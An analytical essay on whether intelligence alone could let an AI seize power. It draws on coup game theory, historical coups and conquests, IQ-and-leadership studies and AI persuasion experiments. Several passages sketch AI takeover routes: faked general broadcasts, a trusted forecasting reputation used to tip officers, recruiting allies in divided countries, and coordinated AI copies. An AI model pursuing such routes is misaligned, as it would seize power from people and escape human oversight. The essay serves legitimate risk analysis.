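Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of Singh's book, quotes his description of a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do whatever the others are doing. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their own politics had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be with the winners, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Both sides also avoid heavy fighting, because each hopes to rule the country afterwards and doesn't want to wreck it. Singh therefore disagrees with scholars who treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful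 side wins, and with those who treat it as a violent election among officers.

Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that wins and loses 3 by joining one that fails, because the penalty may be prison or death. Staying in the barracks gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is p, joining is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is more than 0.75. An officer who detests the government but puts the coup's chances at 70% will stay in the barracks. One who rather likes the government but puts them at 80% will join.

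Suppose, for simplicity, that a coup's chance of success equals the share of officers who join. If every officer expects 70% of the others to join, nobody joins and the coup fails, but if every officer expects 80%, they all join and it succeeds. A difference of ten percentage points in their expectations decides the outcome, even if nobody has changed their mind about the government.

This makes public announcements far more powerful than private ones. Suppose 90% of officers would act on a message that the army has sided with the rebels. If the message reaches them privately, and each guesses that only half of the others have received it, each expects 45% to join and does not join. If it is broadcast on national television, and every officer knows the others are watching, each expects 90% to join and does so too.

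Officers who stay out may also suffer if the coup succeeds. If the new rulers dismiss everyone who held back, and we count dismissal as a loss of 1, joining becomes worthwhile at a 60% chance of success instead of 75%. A rumour about purges can therefore help a coup, even though it gives nobody a reason to like the rebels.

Singh thinks generals do well mainly because their standing and connections let them convince everyone that the coup has already won. One of his cases is Moscow in August 1991, when hardliners tried to remove the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Singh argues that Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them.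 The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off the attack on parliament at the last moment, and soon gave up.

### Whether officers would believe an AI

Yeltsin's side defeated the August 1991 coup in Moscow largely by talking, which is good evidence for the view that a clever AI could win without troops. But Russians had elected Yeltsin president two months earlier, so officers had reason to think that other officers would listen to him. The same claims from a stranger might have had no effect.

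An AI could write privately to every officer in an army at the same moment, with an argument suited to each. In the example above, private messages fail because no officer knows who else has received one. A public announcement would work better if the officers took it as evidence that the coup was winning, which would be reasonable if a losing side could seldom make one.

Suppose officers start by putting the chance that a coup is winning at 30%. A winning coup always gets a well-known general on to the evening news to endorse it, and a losing one manages this one time in ten. After seeing the general, officers should put the chance at

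0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%,

which is enough for them to join. Now suppose AI makes it easy to fake the general, so that a losing coup produces the same broadcast half the time. The broadcast then raises the chance only to 46%, and everyone stays in the barracks. It tips them only if a losing side could produce it less than one time in seven.

Imitation might therefore work once, on officers who didn't expect it. After that, officers would trust broadcasts less and would telephone somebody they knew. Rivals and governments would have AI too, so officers might see three generals on three channels, each endorsing a different side.

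A reputation for honesty could help an AI more than fakes would. Suppose its public forecasts of wars and elections had been right for years, and every officer read them. If it gave a coup an 80% chance, the officers in the example would join and the coup would succeed, but if it gave the coup a 20% chance, they would stay in the barracks and it would fail. Either forecast would come true because people believed it. This seems the most likely way for intelligence alone to decide who rules, since an AI could earn such a reputation just by being right. However, the AI would be choosing between human leaders rather than ruling, and officers would stop relying on its forecasts if they suspected it of picking the winners for its own purposes.

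### When officers care who rules

In the simple version of the example, an officer cares only about ending up on the winning side. Orbach, a historian who has written books about military plots in Germany and Japan, thinks Singh overstates how much this motive drives officers. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they omit the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the world wars.

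On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Adolf Hitler and seize the government. They told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, which is roughly what plotters should do according to Singh's theory, and for a few hours some believed it. But both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers admired Hitler too much to follow anyone else while he was alive. When Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even supporters of the plot began to desert.

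In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several leading politicians. Some senior generals sympathised, and undecided ones began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals did nothing. Even the rebels regarded him as divine, and once his wishes were clear, no one important could support the rising.

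Legitimacy can enter the worked example as a penalty for defying the ruler. If defying an emperor seen as divine lowers an officer's payoff by 2 whether or not the coup wins, even certain victory leaves the officer 1 worse off, so no broadcast will persuade the officer to join. Belief in the ruler also affects what officers expect of each other. A captain who thought the emperor was an ordinary man would still have known that most of his colleagues disagreed, and so had reason to expect them to stay loyal.

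The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes a similar complaint about one of Singh's cases, a coup attempt that collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. The officers' loyalty seems to explain the collapse better than a failure by the plotters to send the right message.

Singh and Orbach disagree about Turkey's failed coup of July 2016. The rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the nation, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the public through a mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh says that a coup must "appear to be inevitable" and that plotters have to silence the stations they aren't using. Orbach replies, in effect, that nobody can silence every channel in a modern country, so both sides will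 keep talking and the better communicators will probably win. If he is right, persuasive skill matters more than it did in 1950, which would help an AI, although in Turkey the skilled communicator was an elected president whom everybody recognised.

### A president whose orders stalled

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had nearly everything an AI would lack when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops and police to the National Assembly. He held office, was commander-in-chief by law, and had his defence minister's support. Scholars call the attempt a self-coup, and it falls outside Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup because he was trying to overpower the legislature rather than unseat the executive.

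Yoon announced martial law at 22:27. The helicopters carrying troops needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would give a clear reason for the flight. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, says the refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes, and they did not reach the Assembly until 23:40. Meanwhile, lawmakers were climbing over walls to get past the police. At 01:02 they voted to demand an end to martial law, and the cabinet lifted it within hours.

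The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough lawmakers arrived to vote. Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, had sent troops to parliament as ordered. But three days later, Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reported him as saying he had not carried out the order to remove the lawmakers because it was clearly illegal.

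Yoon's forces followed many of his orders without firing a shot. Police sealed off the Assembly, soldiers broke windows to get in, and other troops entered the National Election Commission, took the phones of the staff on duty and recorded its computer systems. Resistance mostly began when orders became more extreme or somebody asked about their legal basis. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but didn't cooperate with an order to arrest its members. Yoon phoned the deputy head of the intelligence service and told him to help with arrests, but he ignored the order. One army corps stayed where it was after its legal director said the order she had received was illegal, though other corps sent troops.

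According to the court's judgment, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police". That phrase covers a lot of ambiguous behaviour. Won praises Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge instead of crossing to the Assembly. One special prosecutor accepted that his response was passive or amounted to a refusal. But Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that in August 2026 a second team of prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection, because he had sent the troops out and didn't promptly withdraw them.

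Yoon's failure is strong evidence that a legal right to give orders doesn't ensure that people will obey them, but weaker evidence that a brilliant planner would also have failed. The judges who later convicted Yoon said the plan wasn't very sophisticated and accepted that there had been some effort to limit live ammunition and direct force. A better planner would have expected lawmakers to hurry to the Assembly, and a more ruthless one might have found soldiers willing to shoot. Such soldiers may be scarce, though, because South Koreans remember the army's massacre of protesters in Gwangju in 1980.

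A fairly simple machine might also have changed the result. Colonel Kim wanted to know the purpose of the flight. An automated system that checked only whether the request really came from the army would have let the helicopters through 40 minutes earlier, when fewer lawmakers had arrived. Davidson and colleagues' worry about AI-enabled coups applies to minor desk jobs like Kim's as well as to soldiers.

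The courts have since made joining a coup attempt riskier. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* lists the sentences of those convicted with him, including 30 years for the defence minister and 12 for the police chief, who had balked at the arrests. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, which Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, says was partly for using presidential guards to resist arrest.

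In another case, Yoon was sentenced for sending drones over North Korea to provoke a response he could use as a pretext for martial law. An appeals court cut that sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The appeal against his life sentence is still open. EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors have asked for the death penalty.

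In the worked example, when the loss from a failed coup rises from 3 to 9, the chance of success that officers require rises from 75% to 90%. The case against Colonel Cho complicates this, because if officers who stall face the same charge as officers who obey, the next colonel may refuse at once, or may help the coup win after deciding that it is too late to back out.

### An army that took the capital but not the country

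Unlike Yoon, Myanmar's generals had soldiers who obeyed them. In February 2021 the generals arrested the elected leaders and took over the government within a day. The coup counts as successful under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

More than five years after the coup, Myanmar's army is still fighting for much of the country. Its commander now calls himself president and has a parliament he chose, along with Russian jets and Chinese drones. The resistance held over a third of the country in September, according to *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026), from the small news site YAC News.

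Both sides have recently gained ground. In early November 2026 the army captured a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to state media cited in ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). DVB's *KIA seizes regime outpost in northern Shan State* (2026) reports that two weeks later, fighters from the Kachin ethnic minority took an outpost in the north-east and cut an army supply route from Mandalay. In July, StrategyPage's *Myanmar* (2026) concluded that the military was losing the war, which now looks too confident. The same article reported that a third of the population wasn't getting enough food.

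Myanmar's generals command the army and control the government offices in the cities they hold. Elsewhere they can bomb a town but cannot collect its taxes or open its schools. An AI that captured a capital with an army of machines could end up in the same position, at least if it wanted people to work for it. But the generals are still in office. Weber thought a ruler whose guards shared his interests could do without the consent of everyone else, and Myanmar is some evidence for that, although the generals' rule has brought a long war and a ruined economy.

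Some of this predates the coup. The Kachin have fought Myanmar's governments on and off since the 1960s, and earlier rulers didn't control the whole country either. A country with no armed minorities in its hills might have been easier for the army to control. It also isn't obvious that cleverer generals would have done much better. They might have won over some of their enemies by promising self-rule, but only if those enemies believed them, and Myanmar's army has broken such promises before.

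### A few hundred men and a great many allies

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are much better examples for people who expect an AI takeover. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small groups have sometimes conquered huge societies. He was responding to the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

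Hernán Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and soon took its ruler, Moctezuma, prisoner. Holding him gave Cortés some control of the empire for several months, but it wasn't enough to keep control. In 1520 the city rose up and drove the Spaniards out. They took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city that was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and allied with it.

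Kokotajlo gives these figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521:

| | Cortés and his allies | Aztecs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish soldiers | about 1,000 | none |
| Native warriors | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | none |

The Spaniards won, and later broke their treaties with the cities that had fought beside them and took control of those cities too. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with even fewer men, 168 soldiers, and captured the emperor, Atahualpa, who had just won a civil war against his brother.

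Many people object that disease explains most of Cortés's success. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, and by the time he returned to Tenochtitlan it had broken the Aztec chain of command and weakened many of the soldiers who survived. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't be the main explanation, because it gave no such help to Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period. A critic answered that Albuquerque took trading posts, not civilisations, and that successful military campaigns are common in history. The critic seems right. If whole empires were conquered only where an epidemic had struck, the ports don't show that a small force could have conquered an empire without one. An AI might not have the luck of such a crisis, though it could wait longer for one than Cortés could.

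The local allies matter more for this question. The Spanish made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attackers at Tenochtitlan, depending on the estimate of their allies' numbers. It would be nearly as accurate to say that the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours conquered the Aztecs with Spanish help. The conquest shows that a small group can end up in charge of a vast coalition, and then of the coalition's members, but not that a thousand men could beat an empire on their own. An AI could likewise look for a divided country and offer one side help against the other.

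A superintelligence would have to find allies who didn't expect betrayal. The Tlaxcalans had never dealt with Spain and couldn't know how many more ships would come. People who deal with a superintelligence will know this history. Some may still accept its help, because factions in a civil war often accept help from dangerous allies, and each may fear that its enemy will take the help if it refuses.

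There is no good reason to think the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs. They had steel, horses, ships and guns that millions of other people had spent centuries developing, and Cortés had already seen how Spaniards took over Cuba. His success is evidence that superior technology and useful experience can multiply a small force's power. It supports Bostrom's argument only if an AI could produce such technology by itself and get it built, which is the point his critics dispute. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had since read some history books on the subject and that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

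### Leaders who began with speeches

Cortés at least had cannons. A few leaders appear to have begun with nothing but speech, which an AI would have from the start.

Hitler was an unknown corporal in 1919 when the German army sent him to observe a tiny party in Munich. He joined it, his speeches drew crowds, and within two years he was its leader. In 1923 he attempted a coup, which collapsed when the police opened fire. His party won under 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work. His speaking can't have improved enough in four years to explain that gain, so most of it must have come from the change in his audience's circumstances.

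Even with 37% of the vote, Hitler needed President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint him chancellor. Hindenburg did so in January 1933, on the advice of conservatives who thought they could control Hitler and use his popularity. The most worrying parallel for AI may be that people with authority gave Hitler a share of it because his talent made him useful and they expected to stay in charge.

Ruhollah Khomeini is a better comparison in one respect, because he led much of Iran's revolution from a distance. He spent the 14 years before the revolution in exile, and his supporters circulated his sermons on cassette tapes. An AI could spread recordings just as well. But Khomeini was already a senior cleric, and he had followers in mosques throughout the country who repeated his message and organised the protests. The monarchy fell in February 1979, when army leaders declared the army neutral. By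 then many soldiers had deserted, and the generals could no longer rely on the rest.

These men did turn words into power, but each needed a crisis he hadn't made and early followers who did things he couldn't do alone, such as renting halls, hiding tapes and fighting in the streets. An AI might find such people faster than any human speaker. Many other angry men were making speeches in Munich in 1919, and hardly anyone remembers them. Nobody knows how many equally gifted speakers got nowhere, so we can't tell from these careers how often talent is enough.

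### What the records leave out

The coup data have the same problem, because failed plots are easy to miss, particularly in dictatorships that prefer not to admit to them. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) lists failed attempts that Powell and Thyne's data did not include. The Cline Center also records 281 conspiracies, which are plots that never reached an attempt. If those count as failures, the success rate in its data falls from 54% to 41%, and it would fall further if the Center could include undiscovered plots. Known cases can also be hard to classify. The Cline Center withdrew one version of its data because it had wrongly labelled a single event a conspiracy.

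Powell and Thyne also leave out some successes, because they count only overt attempts. Their data exclude a general who gets his way by hinting at a coup and an adviser who gradually comes to make all of a weak king's decisions. These might be the closest precedents for an AI that gained power through advice and paperwork. Someone who looked only at coups would conclude that taking a state requires soldiers, partly because the definition of a coup excludes most of the ways to do it without them.

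There are so many cases that either side can find one that supports its view. In 1528, seven years after Tenochtitlan fell, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with a Spanish force about twice the size of Pizarro's. He was ambitious and had similar weapons, but he found no rich empire to capture and no lasting allies. About 300 men marched inland, and four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico alive. Writers on AI takeover mention Narváez far less often than Pizarro, but a sceptic who cited only Narváez would also be choosing evidence selectively.

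All of these cases also involved humans on both sides. Yoon's colonels could go to prison, and the officers in Ghana had soldiers to protect. An AI might not fear punishment, but any human officers it recruited would, so the 75% threshold would still apply to them. The comparison would fail if the officers were copies of the AI. Human officers hesitate because the others might not join, but a copy could predict quite well what the other copies would do. An army of copies might therefore change sides all at once, without needing a broadcast to prompt it or having a colonel who would question the purpose of a flight.

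## Studies of cognitive ability among leaders

The Swedish army tested the intelligence of nearly every Swedish man born between the 1950s and the 1970s, usually at 18. Researchers have since matched the scores to records of who later became a mayor, a member of parliament or a chief executive, so they can measure whether more intelligent men in Sweden end up with more power.

### Swedish politicians

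Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used records of more than 200,000 people who stood for Swedish office between 1982 and 2010. They had army test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. On average, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above. These gaps equal about 10 and 13 IQ points, since a standard deviation is 15 points on most IQ tests.

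Cognitive scores rose at each step from failed candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains little of this. Elected politicians also scored higher than their brothers, and that gap was about 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

The army also had psychologists interview the conscripts who scored at least 5 out of 9 on the cognitive test and rate them for leadership, based on traits such as persistence and emotional stability. The averages below, from Dal Bó and colleagues, are for men in 2011, except in the first row, which pools election years from 1991 to 2010.

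| | Cognitive score (1–9) | Leadership score (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Political scientists have higher average cognitive ability than politicians, but they scored much lower for leadership. Mayors scored slightly lower than members of parliament on both measures, although Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. Swedish municipalities run the schools, care for the elderly and employ a fifth of the country's workers.

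Swedish parties rank their own candidates, and voters rarely change the order. These figures therefore mostly reflect whom party colleagues promote, in a stable democracy where campaigning costs candidates almost nothing. Someone trying to win over a crowd or a regiment might need a different mix of abilities.

### Chief executives and the claim about height

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army tests for 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, which is the psychologists' rating of qualities such as initiative and emotional stability.

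Most people with these advantages never run a large company. Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height into one score and found that more than 60,000 men scored higher than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of those men were managers, so a lack of interest in business can't explain why these managers did not get the top jobs. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

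In the essay on intelligence and power, Patel suggested that extreme power might correlate even less with skill at handling abstract concepts and rotating shapes than it does with height. The Swedish test is a fair check on this because it measures such skills, including picturing how a piece of metal would fold. The median large-company chief executive was taller than 74% of men and scored higher than 83% in cognitive ability. Intelligence also clearly counted for more than height in predicting who became a chief executive, with weights of 58% for noncognitive ability, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height. An extra centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

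Running a company isn't extreme power, though, and no comparable test scores exist for heads of government. The height claim is popular largely because of American presidential elections. Stulp et al. (2013) trace it to popular books, one of which reported that the taller candidate won 80% of the 20 elections from 1904 to 1980. If height made no difference, the taller candidate would win 16 or more of 20 elections less than 1% of the time. But a writer who can choose the first and last election can make a pattern look stronger than it is. Over all elections, taller candidates have tended to get more votes but have not been significantly more likely to become president. Even a strong result would not show whether height matters more than intelligence, because nobody tested the candidates' intelligence.

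### What a correlation of 0.27 means

In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) combined 151 samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they corrected for samples with too narrow a range of ability. They concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than researchers had thought.

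Suppose the true figure is 0.27 and both traits follow a bell curve. Someone three standard deviations above average in ability, which is about one person in 740, has an expected leadership score of

3 × 0.27 = 0.81

standard deviations above average, or about the 79th percentile. So a person cleverer than 99.9% of the population should, on average, be a better leader than 79% of it. The average conceals a wide spread. About one in five people this clever would be worse than average at leading.

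A weak correlation can still matter a lot at the extremes. About 6% of these very clever people would be among the best 1% of leaders, nearly six times the rate for people in general. But they are so rare that they would make up less than 1% of that top group. The top group would average only 0.72 standard deviations above the population in ability, which is close to what Dal Bó and colleagues found for mayors and members of parliament. If intelligence is one of many things that help, we should expect leaders to be only somewhat cleverer than average.

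The correlation also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose a ministry hires only people who are at least one standard deviation above average in ability. Each extra point of ability still helps its staff as much as it helps anyone else, but the staff differ much less from one another in ability, so the correlation among them falls from 0.27 to about 0.12. A researcher who studied only this ministry might conclude that intelligence barely matters there, even though the ministry required high ability of everyone it hired.

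Judge and colleagues combined studies of leadership in ordinary groups, which provide little evidence about control of a state. In these studies, leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests. Perhaps seeming intelligent wins followers, or perhaps people assume that whoever is in charge must be intelligent. An AI with a reputation for brilliance could benefit from the first effect, but could benefit from the second only once it was already in charge.

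### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader can be too intelligent for a group. In his theory, people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation cleverer than they are, while anyone cleverer than the leader is a likely critic. Let x be the leader's ability in standard deviations above the group's average, and let Φ(x) be the share of the group below that level. The leader's influence is the share who can follow minus the share who might criticise:

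[Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)] − [1 − Φ(x)].

This is largest at x = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, so the ideal leader would be about 18 IQ points above the group's average. The ideal would be higher in a group of brilliant people and lower in a group that cared more about getting along than about its task.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) later tested the theory in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* They studied 379 middle managers, mostly from multinational companies, and had intelligence scores for 171 of them. About eight colleagues rated each manager. The researchers assumed that subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected ratings to peak for managers with an IQ of about 124. Ratings on eight of the ten measures of good leadership rose with the manager's IQ, levelled off at around 120 and then fell. Intelligence didn't predict ratings of bad leadership,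 such as neglecting the job, although the researchers had expected it to.

The evidence for the fall is weak. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 managers scored 128 or above. The managers had also already been promoted, and a company may promote a brilliant engineer despite poor social skills. Its cleverest managers could therefore be worse at dealing with people than equally clever people elsewhere.

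Being rated highly is also different from doing the job well. Antonakis and colleagues cite Simonton's earlier research, which found that more brilliant American presidents generally performed better but the brightest won office by the narrowest margins. They also quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical 1969 remark that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". If that is right, an AI might be better at governing than at getting people to let it govern.

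Taken literally, Simonton's formula implies that hardly anyone would follow a superintelligence. If a leader were five standard deviations above the group's average, only about three people in 100,000 would be close enough in intelligence to understand it. But the theory assumes that leaders can't simplify what they say without sounding condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. That assumption is reasonable for a manager addressing a meeting, whereas an AI that talks to people separately could adapt its explanation to each of them.

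If everyone can understand the leader, Simonton's theory reduces to the claim that influence depends on how many people are less intelligent than the leader. More intelligence then never reduces influence, but it soon adds little. A leader two standard deviations above average is already more intelligent than 97.7% of the group, so even an unlimited increase in ability could impress only the remaining 2.3%. This version leaves out anything the extra ability might produce, such as a cure or a weapon, which might win over people who were not impressed by intelligence alone.

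### Whether ability stops mattering near the top

Pay is an imperfect proxy for power, but researchers have much more data on it. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's cognitive test scores from the army with their later wages. Better-paid men generally scored higher, but average scores stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, where they were one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers thought extreme success was more likely to come from luck or family resources than from ability.

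Newer work suggests this may not hold generally. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Terviö made the same comparison for Finland, where the army also tests conscripts, and found no plateau. The top 1% of earners were on average at the 80th percentile of ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and the relationship grew steeper towards the top. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then found much the same pattern in Norway, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

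Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden differs. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that rich Swedes report more of their income as returns on capital, which would leave them out of the top wage group, or that future high earners in Sweden put less effort into the test. Adams and colleagues also found that Swedish chief executives' pay kept rising with ability in a nearly straight line, which fits the Finnish pattern better than the Swedish one.

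The data from Finland and Norway support the idea of a minimum threshold. Almost none of the top-earning men there had the lowest scores, while some men with high scores earned very little. Scores also overlapped a great deal between income groups. A quarter of Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored higher than the typical man at the 98th.

Even if pay rose steeply with intelligence, that wouldn't show that intelligence brings political power. Linköping University (2023) reports that in the Swedish data, differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their cognitive ability.

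### Why intelligence might matter more for nations

Garett Jones argues in the book *Hive Mind* (2015) that a nation's average IQ matters much more to a person's prosperity than the person's own IQ does. An extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual, but when Jones compares countries, an extra point of average IQ goes with a difference in average income several times as large. He thinks this is because people benefit from the intelligence of those around them. In his account, more intelligent groups save more, cooperate better and vote for more sensible economic policies, and a skilled surgeon is worth more in a hospital where nobody else makes mistakes.

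Patel's contrast between individual and national correlations doesn't by itself show that intelligence works mostly through groups, because averaging can raise a correlation. Suppose ability and income correlate at 0.27 among individuals, and nobody's income depends on other people's ability. If people are then divided into groups of 1,000, with average abilities that typically differ by 0.3 standard deviations, good and bad luck mostly cancel out within each group. The correlation between average ability and average income rises to about 0.94, even though an extra point of ability is worth the same as before. Jones's comparison of how much income goes with each point is better evidence, since averaging wouldn't change that.

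It still depends on national IQ figures that deserve little trust. Many come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who published estimates for 185 countries in 2002. They had test results for only 81 and estimated the other 104 from neighbouring or similar countries. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa more systematically and found an average IQ of about 82, while Lynn had put it below 70. Even the higher figure may reflect schooling and familiarity with tests more than ability.

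Prosperity can itself raise test scores, and scores can change quickly within one country. In Terviö's Finnish data, conscripts born in the mid-1970s scored on average about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points, higher than those born in 1962.

Jones's idea that people's ability benefits others in their group could still be right despite all of this, because it doesn't depend on one dataset. But his evidence is about prosperity, which doesn't guarantee power. Switzerland is richer per person than Russia or China but has far less power over other countries.

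### Why these results don't extend to a superintelligence

These studies can't predict how well an AI far more intelligent than any human would lead. They included only humans, few of them exceptional. The Swedish scale gives the top 4% of men the same score, 9, so it can't distinguish a good engineer from John von Neumann. IQ ranks people against other people, and no data show what happens to leadership far outside the human range. It would therefore be meaningless to place an AI 20 standard deviations above the average person, multiply by 0.27, and predict that its leadership would be 5.4 standard deviations above average.

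Traits are also correlated in humans. Among Swedish men, cognitive scores had a correlation of 0.34 with leadership scores, so part of what looks like an effect of intelligence may come from persistence or a calm temperament. An AI's abilities needn't be related in the same way. We can't tell from studies of humans whether developers would produce a system that is brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at judging people, or one that they had also trained to be patient and tactful.

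The studies also can't show how much an advantage matters if nearly all their subjects had it, because correlations depend on differences between people. Every man in the Swedish data could own a company in his own name, nearly all could stand for election, and colleagues could meet them and ask their old friends about them. An AI starts without these advantages, and they might matter more than the 13 IQ points that separate a member of parliament from the average man.

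An organisation may be a fairer comparison for an AI than a person is. Like a large organisation, an AI running as many copies could work on thousands of problems at once, know more than any individual and carry on for centuries. Some organisations have become governments. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants, and by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers. It gained this power without needing geniuses as directors, helped by a royal charter and loans from Indian bankers. In 1765, after the company had defeated his forces, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

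The East India Company also depended on its followers. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the British government took over its territories the next year. An AI staffed by copies of itself might have less to fear from its staff, but it would still need a charter, lenders and a tax base, or some replacement for them.

The cleverest organisations don't always gain the most power. Sweden's university economists are cleverer on average than its members of parliament, but parliament sets the universities' budgets. Nobody has measured the intelligence of organisations well enough to say whether the cleverest usually gain the most power.

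## Experiments on persuasion, strategy and cooperation by AI

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers can measure how well present AI systems persuade people, bargain for allies or fight a stronger force. Bostrom and others expect an AI to use these skills to gain power. Researchers have studied persuasion most, because the experiments need little more than a screen and a willing participant.

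### How far a conversation moves an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on a total of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the models were told only to be as persuasive as they could, participants ended up about 8 points out of 100 closer to the model's side than a control group did. When the models were told to use facts and evidence, the effect was nearly 11 points. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained.

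More powerful models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised one small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Computing power is a rough measure of intelligence, and the data end with models from early 2025, so a superintelligence might be far more persuasive than the trend predicts. Still, there is no sign in the data that persuasion rises sharply as models improve.

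Tailoring arguments to the listener increased persuasion by less than a point on average. This counts against the idea that an AI could send each officer in an army the one argument that would work on him. Including more checkable claims helped most, and each claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

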